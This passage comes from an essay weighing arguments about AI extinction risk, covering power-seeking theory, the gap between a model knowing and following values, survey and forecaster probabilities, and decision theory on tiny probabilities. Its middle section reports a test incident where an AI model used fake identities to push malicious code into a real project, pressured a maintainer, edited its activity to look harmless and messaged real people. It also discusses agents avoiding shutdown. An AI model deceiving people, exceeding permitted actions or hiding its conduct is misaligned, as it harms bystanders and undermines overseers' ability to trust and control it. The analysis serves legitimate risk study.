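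Other researchers have tried to show mathematically that AI agents would tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward. One state is shutdown, which the agent can never leave. They shuffled the rewards among the states in every possible way and worked out the agent's best course each time. Under most shuffles, the agent does better to avoid shutdown, because staying on keeps more states within reach. As a rough illustration, if shutdown were one of ten states where the agent could end up, it would have the highest reward in only a tenth of the shuffles.

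Thorstad accepts the mathematics but questions its relevance to real AI systems. He argues that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, and that developers do not set a model's values by shuffling them among outcomes. For example, Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would describe a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one.

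He also alters Turner's model by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same method of counting implies that most agents would go there. So either developers have an easy way to make AI safe, or counting states is a poor guide to what an intelligent agent would do. The second seems right, and it undermines the inference from Turner's theorem to how an actual AI would behave.

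Thorstad's argument is strong against the claim that catastrophic power-seeking follows from intelligence alone, but weaker as a reason to think such behaviour is unlikely. He asks for evidence about a wide range of agents, but a single sufficiently powerful AI might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and companies will train many AIs. He is optimistic mainly because language models understand morality, but his evidence from GPT-4o is about what the model said it would do.

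### Understanding human values and acting on them

Several other skeptics also appeal to what a superintelligence would understand. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two incompatible senses. Proponents assume that AI would have general intelligence when they explain how it could outdo people at everything, and general intelligence includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. They then explain why such an AI would keep a destructive goal by relying on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon find that thesis plausible only if intelligence means skill at achieving whatever goal one already has.

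The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that a machine could surpass people in every other respect yet lack the common sense to grasp the human values behind an instruction. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and well-known AI optimist, sees a contradiction in an AI clever enough to take over the world but not clever enough to question a foolish goal.

The standard reply is that knowing a value is different from acting on it. A confidence trickster needs to understand what his victims care about. Similarly, a superintelligence could know that people would object to its plan, and understand every argument against it, without wanting to stop. This answers the charge of contradiction, because an AI can be generally intelligent and still lack the motive that Mitchell and Andreessen expect intelligence to supply.

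Müller and Cannon could respond that an AI able to examine its goals might give up a bad one. It might, but it would need a standard for judging that goal. If the standard came from its other goals, the outcome would depend on what those were. If recognising a moral truth is enough to motivate any rational being, intelligence would offer some protection, but philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is. The earlier reply shows only that understanding does not guarantee good behaviour, though people who use it sometimes take it to show that the two are unrelated. Mitchell's point still gives some reason for optimism, since it should be easier to train an AI to respect human values if it already knows what they are.

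El Louadi and Andreessen also complain that claims about the danger from superintelligence are unfalsifiable. Andreessen asked in 2023 what the testable hypothesis was, and how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone. The complaint is fair for some claims. Koçak and colleagues quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comparing permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and no period of safe operation, however long, could refute that. Nor could anyone learn from an extinction afterwards. But researchers can now check predictions about many of the steps leading to it, such as the prediction that an AI may recognise an action as harmful and take it anyway.

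### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, an AI took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

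In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code, and created several fake identities to press one maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

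The maintainer rejected the code. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The conditions of the test explain part of this behaviour. Nobody had told the model not to deceive people or attack outside targets. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led it to conclude that the exercise had no legitimate solution. But it behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended.

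The model may also have thought that its targets were part of the simulation. Four earlier incidents investigated by Anthropic give this explanation some support, since its models had been told they had no internet access when they did. In AISI's test, however, internet access was deliberate, and follow-up experiments make the explanation less convincing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of what it had done, then either let it continue or asked whether attacking would be harmful. It often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model attacked no less often when the summary was edited to make clear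 that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. It frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its mistakes always allowed it to continue.

This is direct evidence that a language model can state a moral objection without acting on it, so GPT-4o's answer about cancer trials is weak evidence of what a model would do in the middle of a difficult task. It also supports a modest form of instrumental convergence. Nobody asked Mythos 5 to deceive anyone or recruit helpers, but it adopted both as means to its goal.

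AISI concluded that the agent acted to complete its assigned task and that the maintainer mattered to it only as an obstacle, so the case is not evidence of a drive to exterminate. None of the agents tried to break out of the secure environment that separated them from AISI's other systems. Nor does the case establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because being willing to deceive a stranger and put other people's computers at risk is very far from being willing to disempower humanity. But the standard argument for extinction requires an AI that lets its task outweigh serious harm to people, not one that hates them, and Mythos 5 let its task outweigh such harm on a small scale.

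The behaviour also varied considerably between models. For *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point. Kumari's article, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. If better training is the reason, developers can narrow the gap between a model's knowledge and its behaviour, as Thorstad would hope. If the newer models are only better at recognising tests, the improvement might not hold outside them.

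## How low the probability is, and whether anyone can know it

How hard it would be to kill everyone and how models such as Mythos 5 behave are both evidence about how likely extinction is, but neither gives a probability. The probabilities quoted in public debate mostly come from asking people for estimates. AI researchers typically answer 5 or 10 per cent, while forecasters with good track records answer well under 1 per cent, though the two groups have usually answered different questions.

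### What researchers and forecasters say

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. Most of them received one of three questions about extinction. The first was how probable it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. In the second, the specified cause was people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10 per cent (mean 19.4). The third was the first question with a limit of 100 years, and the median answer was 5 per cent (mean 14.4).

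No version of the question was about extinction alone. A researcher who expected AI to leave people alive but permanently powerless would have given a high answer to the basic question, so these researchers' estimates of extinction itself could be much lower. The second version also got higher estimates than the first. This is inconsistent, because the second version covered only disasters caused by losing control of AI, which cannot be more probable than such disasters caused by AI in any way. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to believe in.

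AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the basic question doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. The doubling makes the change look bigger than it was, because the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, and the median had only just reached 10 per cent, with 51 per cent of respondents across all versions of the question giving that answer or higher. In 2023 that share was between 41 and 51 per cent, depending on the version.

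The disagreement among researchers is more striking than the change. A quarter of the 2024 respondents put the probability at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. The political commentator Richard Hanania concludes from this that the field cannot agree on anything (Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*).

Only 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the 40 per cent or so who gave at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster would really be about 20 per cent of the field. The same correction would cut the 51 per cent in the later survey to about 26 per cent. That would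 be a big revision, but about a quarter of AI researchers would still see at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster.

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the median audience member chose the 40 to 60 per cent band. Presumably, people who thought the danger absurd did not attend. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a recent newspaper poll that asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at one Swedish university said 60 to 80 per cent, others called the risk low, and a third group said too little was known to estimate it.

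Experts' familiarity with the arguments doesn't settle who is right. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had encountered few of the core ideas in AI safety. In Grace and colleagues' survey, respondents who had thought more about the risk tended to give higher probabilities. The arguments may persuade people who study them, but people who already find a danger plausible are also more likely to study it.

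Forecasters give lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, debated one another's estimates. Participants estimated the risk of extinction itself, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause it by 2100. The median AI expert gave about 3 per cent, a figure that IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* still cites as a benchmark.

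The institute's newer panel of experts forecast a less extreme event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. In May and June 2026 the panel put the chance at 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Extinction caused by AI would count as such a catastrophe, so experts who answered consistently would give it no higher a probability. The institute also polled four leading AI models in September 2026, and their median forecasts were higher, at 6 per cent by 2050 and 12.3 per cent by 2100. The best models now forecast about as well as superforecasters on ordinary questions, but nobody knows whether they can do so for an unprecedented catastrophe.

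AI safety researchers have become more alarmed since all these polls were taken. On 5 November METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. The magazine notes that this is an outlying view even in his small community, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report. A new survey might well give higher figures, but the last large one to ask researchers about extinction is two years old.

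### Multiplying the steps

One argument for a low probability is that extinction by AI requires many things to happen, and a story can sound plausible at every step and still be improbable as a whole. If each of six steps has a 50 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all six is about 1.6 per cent.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, made the best-known calculation of this kind in 2021. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

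1. It becomes feasible to build AI agents that plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks: 0.65.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them: 0.80.
3. Agents that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do: 0.40.
4. Some agents in use do seek power in this way and cause enormous damage: 0.65.
5. Their power grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its own: 0.40.
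6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe: 0.95.

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, which is well within the range that the method allows. Lowering each of the first five figures by ten percentage points reduces the product to 1.8 per cent, and raising each by ten points increases it to 12 per cent. Few people could be confident that their estimate of any one step was accurate to within ten points.

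The multiplication works only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who asks in 2026 whether AI will take power from humanity may think of today's chatbots and say 5 per cent. But step 5 is about a world in which AI agents have already escaped their makers' control and done vast damage, and there 5 per cent might be far too low. If two steps each have a 10 per cent chance and would both result from the same cause, the chance of both is 10 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

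The same mistake can also make a risk look much too large. In a study led by MIT, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody did more to prevent it. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the study is not about extinction. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, there would be an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against combining the estimates, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

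### Counting the ways to survive

A chain of steps towards disaster can make disaster look like the outcome that needs explaining. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask what would keep humanity alive. They name four safeguards:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
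- Alignment: powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying people.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The paper works out the result for several imaginary people, each of whom estimates how likely every safeguard is to work if the previous ones have failed:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
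|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each safeguard, but the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times as high. So modest disagreements about each safeguard can produce enormous disagreements about the overall risk.

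Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is overconfident, because every safeguard faces a serious difficulty. AI keeps improving, competing countries have little reason to accept a ban, people and AI may want the same resources, and oversight would have to be almost perfect. They conclude that the chance of destruction is at least about 5 per cent. For example, if the two plateaus together have at most an 80 per cent chance of saving us, alignment and oversight together need at least a 75 per cent chance to keep the chance of destruction to 5 per cent.

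That standard is demanding but not absurd. The table has nobody between the moderate and the strong optimist, and someone who gave each safeguard a 70 per cent chance of working would put the chance of destruction at 0.8 per cent. Besides extinction, the paper also counts as destruction a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices. If one in ten cases of destruction killed everyone, the moderate optimist's estimate of the chance of extinction would be about 0.6 per cent.

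Counting safeguards doesn't change the logic either. Carlsmith multiplies the chances that six things go wrong, and Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that four safeguards fail. Someone with consistent beliefs about the same event would get the same answer from both methods. But people's beliefs aren't consistent, and many people are reluctant to go far from 50 per cent on anything they are unsure about. Someone who answered 50 per cent throughout would get 1.6 per cent from six steps and 6.25 per cent from four safeguards, and most of the difference would come from the number of parts the problem was divided into.

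The period an estimate covers also matters. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while *AI Survival Stories* covers a few thousand years. On oversight, it argues that danger will sometimes get ahead of safety for a while, and that over a long enough time one of these episodes is likely to be fatal. A risk of 1 per cent per century would compound to 26 per cent over 3,000 years. A skeptic could accept this argument and still think extinction this century very unlikely.

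Both calculations are useful mainly for getting people to say which step they doubt, since neither establishes a probability. After the progress of the past two years, a skeptic can hardly rely much on a technical plateau, and has to rely on the other safeguards or on the physical difficulty of killing everyone.

### Whether the numbers are worth anything

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence, think governments should ignore all such estimates. They first published their argument in 2024 and reposted it in 2026 because, in their view, the newer estimates are no more rigorous. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a probability can be justified to someone who doubts it in only three ways, and that all three fail here.

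The usual way to estimate a probability is to count similar events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no comparable record for AI. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

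A theory can sometimes let people estimate a risk without a record of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids, although no asteroid has ended a human civilisation, because asteroids obey well-understood physics. Nobody has a theory like that for how AI will develop or how governments would react to it. Carlsmith's calculation doesn't provide one, because its six inputs are his own judgements.

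That leaves expert judgement. We trust weather forecasters because we can check whether it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which they predict a 70 per cent chance. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains that nobody can score forecasts of extinction this way, because there is only one world and nobody would survive an extinction to check them. With a thousand similar worlds, we could count the extinctions and compare the total with the roughly four implied by the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the roughly thirty implied by the experts' 3 per cent.

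Judgement is also easily swayed. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower answers. AI researchers are used to working with numbers and may be harder to sway, but the difference between 5 and 10 per cent still deserves little trust.

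Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on political grounds. They hold that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stopped companies from releasing open models, for example, would owe those companies an explanation, and a forecaster's hunch would not be enough. In their view, talk of P(doom), shorthand for the probability of disaster, serves to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification".

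This seems right as an objection to quoting "10 per cent" as though someone had measured it, but it counts just as much against the skeptic's first premise. If no record, theory or expert can establish that extinction is likely, none can establish that it is very unlikely either. Richards and colleagues' phrase "an extremely unlikely scenario" is also a claim about probability, even though it contains no number. A skeptic who dismisses the survey of AI researchers as guesswork cannot rely on the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

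Narayanan and Kapoor can largely avoid this problem because their conclusion is about what justifies government action, which doesn't require them to say how likely extinction is. But that makes their argument different from the skeptic's. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI, which is a political principle, not a finding about the danger. They also rely on a judgement of likelihood when they remark that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion. That is sensible only because an invasion seems very improbable, which nobody has established with a validated model.

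Doubt about the estimates can push a low figure up. Suppose a skeptic thinks the chance of extinction is one in 10,000, but gives even odds that researchers who say 10 per cent understand the matter better. The skeptic's overall probability should then be about 5 per cent, because the average depends almost entirely on the higher figure. To stay near one in 10,000, the skeptic must be nearly certain that those researchers are wrong, and the unreliability of all such estimates is a poor reason to be that certain.

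This reasoning needs a limit, or anyone could make a fantasy respectable by assigning it a high probability. The even odds in the example have to come from evidence. Companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and testers have watched a model deceive strangers to finish a task, while nobody has evidence that aliens are on their way. These facts justify taking AI more seriously than an alien invasion, but they don't show whether the probability is 0.1 or 10 per cent.

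A reader commenting on Hanania's article points out that some forecasters who give a low probability of extinction surely expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, their forecasts don't prove that restrictions are unnecessary, just as a low number of fires doesn't prove that a city can close its fire stations.

### What forecasters got wrong about AI

Nobody can yet check forecasts of extinction by 2100, but people can check the same groups' forecasts of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

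Some of the misses were very large. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have done it in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given such a result only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had scored 94 per cent by September.

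The superforecasters' low figure looks less authoritative now, since they were the worst of the expert groups at predicting the technology it concerns. But progress in AI is only one of the things that determine whether everyone dies, so a group that underestimated progress did not necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction by a similar amount. If Carlsmith had been certain of his first two steps, that capable agents would be feasible and that people would have strong reasons to use them, his total would have risen only from 5 per cent to 10 per cent. Similarly, if a superforecaster arrived at 0.38 per cent by giving superhuman AI a 30 per cent chance of arriving this century, raising that chance to 90 per cent would triple the estimate, to about 1.1 per cent.

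Todd's scoring gives another reason for caution. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Their errors were about what AI could do. Extinction would require AI to act on the physical world on an enormous scale, so a forecaster's record of predicting AI's results on mathematics tests may be a poor guide to their judgement about it. The errors are also not fully independent, since Todd attributes many of his own to a single mistake, doubting that the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue.

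Even so, the speed of progress probably affects Carlsmith's later steps as well as the first two. If powerful AI arrives decades earlier than people expected, researchers have less time to work out how to build it safely and governments have less time to prepare. If the first two steps were certain and this loss of time raised the probabilities of the third and fifth from 0.40 to 0.50 each, the total would be 15 per cent, three times Carlsmith's original figure. However, AI that speeds up research in general might also speed up safety research, which would lower those two probabilities again.

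## Whether a tiny chance of extinction must count

Some people argue that extinction would be so bad that even a very small chance of it deserves attention. Richards and colleagues compare this argument to Blaise Pascal's wager on God's existence. They reply that anyone who took that wager at face value would become a monk and stop caring about family or politics. They think the AI version leads to similar extremes, such as bombing data centres.

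They grant that extinction by AI, unlike hell, is scientifically possible. But they object to treating it as infinitely bad, and they believe societies handle improbable disasters, such as asteroid strikes, more sensibly.

### Spending on asteroids

Their claim that the world spends little on preventing an asteroid strike was once true. For five years after a 2005 law on the search for dangerous asteroids, NASA spent less than $4 million a year on that search, less than the travel budget of its headquarters staff, according to The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*.

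Spending has risen greatly since then. NASA requested $304.2 million for planetary defence in its *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), including $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor. The Space Review describes NEO Surveyor as a $1.2 billion space telescope that will help NASA find at least 90 per cent of nearby asteroids 140 metres or more across. The White House kept the telescope even when it proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 46 per cent, as Dreier (2026) reports in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*.

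Still, planetary defence takes only about 1 per cent of NASA's budget, and nobody keeps a spacecraft ready to deflect an asteroid. Nancy Chabot led DART, the mission that tested deflection in 2022. Artvoice's *Asteroids Aren’t New — But NASA’s Budget Crisis Is* (2026) quotes her: "We don't have another DART just lying around." So Richards and colleagues are right that asteroids are not a top priority.

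But asteroids are also very unlikely to wipe out humanity. The essay *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance of a "planet killer" collision at between one in a million and one in ten million per century. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction by AI, one of the lower estimates, is at least 3,800 times as high. Low spending on asteroid risk therefore justifies low spending on AI risk only if AI is about as unlikely to kill everyone, which is the point in dispute.

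The comparison with asteroids may even count against the skeptic, since the United States spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on them. However, much of that money is for dealing with asteroids too small to cause extinction. An asteroid 140 metres across could destroy a city but not humanity, and asteroids of that size hit the Earth far more often than those that could kill everyone.

### When the stake is finite

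Richards and colleagues are right that expected value breaks down when the stakes are infinite. Halving the risk of extinction would then have the same infinite expected value as lowering it by one part in a trillion, so a government could not use the calculation to choose between them. But extinction would kill a finite number of people. With finite stakes, a smaller probability always means a smaller expected loss, and at some point the loss is too small to justify spending money on preventing it rather than on something else.

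We can estimate where that point lies by comparing extinction with malaria. GiveWell is an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives average costs of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved, depending on the charity. At $5,000 each, a billion dollars would save 200,000 lives. To do as well by preventing extinction, the same money would have to save 200,000 of the 8.2 billion people now alive on average:

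200,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 1 in 41,000

So a billion dollars spent on AI safety would match the malaria charities if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 41,000. If the probability started at 1 per cent, the money would have to remove about a 400th of it. The required reduction might be slightly smaller, because GiveWell funds the best opportunities first and expects later donations to save fewer lives per dollar. If the cost of saving a life doubled, a reduction of 1 in 82,000 would be enough.

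Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from being born. If a billion people at a time lived for a century each, and humanity lasted another billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ future people. Counting all of them changes the result completely:

200,000 ÷ 10¹⁶ = 1 in 50 billion

This second calculation implies that we should let 200,000 people die of malaria to fund a project with a 1 in 50 billion chance of preventing extinction. Someone who thinks that never being born harms nobody can reject this calculation and still accept the first.

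Fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of a good enough outcome outweighs any certain good. If we count only people alive today, the possible benefit of preventing extinction is limited to 8.2 billion lives. If we also count future people, the benefit depends on a guess about how many there could be, and a larger guess can always make up for a smaller chance. If humanity settled other planets and the number were 10³⁰, a one in five million billion billion chance of preventing extinction would save 200,000 lives in expectation.

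### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue about the danger of this kind of reasoning. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal refuses an offer of ten times the money because he thinks the chance of being repaid is perhaps one in a thousand. He also refuses 2,000 times the money, because the more the mugger promises, the less Pascal believes him.

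The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, which is 1 in 10¹⁶. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days:

1,000 quadrillion × (1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) = 100 happy days on average

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics. He wonders whether infinite values are the problem, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over his wallet. So replacing an infinite stake with a finite one answers the objection as Richards and colleagues stated it, but a large enough finite stake can lead to much the same absurdity.

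Pascal's mistake may have been to name a probability before he heard the promise. If the probability he gave had kept falling as fast as the promises grew, the mugger could never have persuaded him. This is a good defence against a stranger who offers only his word, but it is less helpful with extinction, because the possible size of the future doesn't depend on the word of anyone asking for money. The mugger in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, who only wants a pint of beer, relies instead on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the minute chance that an everyday action could affect it.

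### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as the view that a gamble with any chance of winning above zero is better than any certain good, if the prize is large enough. Most people would conclude that something is wrong with this reasoning, but Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has even stranger consequences.

One of his arguments, which he takes from the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead, starts with the option of saving one life for certain. A 99.9999 per cent chance of saving ten billion lives seems better. It seems better still to multiply that probability by 0.999999 again if vastly more lives could be saved. Each step seems like an improvement, but after about 25 million of them the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in 50 billion. If every gamble is better than the one before it, the last is better than saving one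 life for certain.

Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* describes a choice between three options. Recklessness means accepting every trade of a slightly lower chance for a much larger prize. Timidity means refusing at least one such trade, however large the prize. The third option is to deny that a series of improvements always adds up to an improvement. Wilkinson admits that timidity may seem easy to accept, so he tries to show that its implications are worse than they appear.

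One way to stop enormous numbers from dominating every decision is to assume that each additional life adds less value than the last, so that the total can never exceed some maximum. But the value of saving lives then depends on how many good lives there have already been. Someone choosing between two charities might have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even though neither charity can affect those lives. Another way is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold. But then a trivial benefit with a probability just above the threshold counts for more than saving billions of lives with a probability just below it.

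These difficulties are real, but they don't oblige anyone to pay the mugger. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some arguments for fanaticism count against only certain moderate views, and that others raise problems fanatics face too. It seems reasonable to be more confident that Pascal should keep his wallet than that any general theory of choice is correct. It is harder for a moderate to explain where ordinary reasoning should stop.

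### Drawing a line

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat probabilities below some very small threshold as zero, whatever is at stake. According to Wilkinson, part of Monton's case is that people live only once. Someone who could gamble often enough would be sensible to accept every gamble with a good average return, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win at odds like the mugger's.

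Wilkinson replies that many people make decisions that affect the world, so even fanatical gambles will eventually succeed if enough people take them. That seems doubtful here, because if each billion-dollar project has a 1 in 50 billion chance of success, humanity would need about 50 billion projects to expect one success. Together they would cost as much as the world now produces in hundreds of thousands of years.

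Monton's threshold is not the only one on offer. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists his suggestion alongside those of two eighteenth-century thinkers, Buffon and Condorcet. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. The choice of threshold makes a great difference to the examples above:

| Threshold | 1 in 41,000 (people now alive) | 1 in 50 billion (future people too) | 1 in 10 quadrillion (the mugger) |
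|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | Count | Ignore | Ignore |
| Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion | Count | Count | Ignore |

Monton's rule lets Pascal refuse to hand over his wallet, but its threshold is too low to rule out diverting money from malaria charities to work on extinction risk. A skeptic who wants to ignore a 1 in 50 billion chance needs a much higher threshold and a reason for setting it there. Monton thinks people may choose different thresholds, within reason.

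Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, reject any threshold below which a risk counts as "de minimis", or too small to bother with. Their main objection is that many negligible risks can add up to a serious one. Suppose a chemical gives each of 50 million people a one-in-ten-million chance of dying. Officials who consider one person or one small town at a time may call the risk negligible every time, yet about five people will die. Extinction risks could add up in the same way. If a regulator ignored any risk below 1 in 100,000, a thousand companies could each take a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing everyone, and the total risk would be about 1 in 200.

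The obvious remedy, adding up the small risks before applying the threshold, would require a regulator assessing one chemical to consider every other chemical people encounter now or in the future. Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that nobody can do this, and that trying to would defeat the purpose of a rule meant to save effort.

They also imagine a committee choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one very slightly raises the risk of cancer. If the committee treats that risk as zero, it has no reason to prefer the safer paint, even at the same price. Ignoring small probabilities can also mean passing up good opportunities. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars from −1 to a million. The game is clearly worth playing, but each result has a probability of only about one in a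 million, so a player who ignored probabilities that small would see no reason to play.

Pruss proposes an amended rule to deal with this. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, instead replaces the probability threshold with a conception of risk based on how abnormal an event would be. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) reject that version too. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either leads back to fanatical choices or produces circular preferences.

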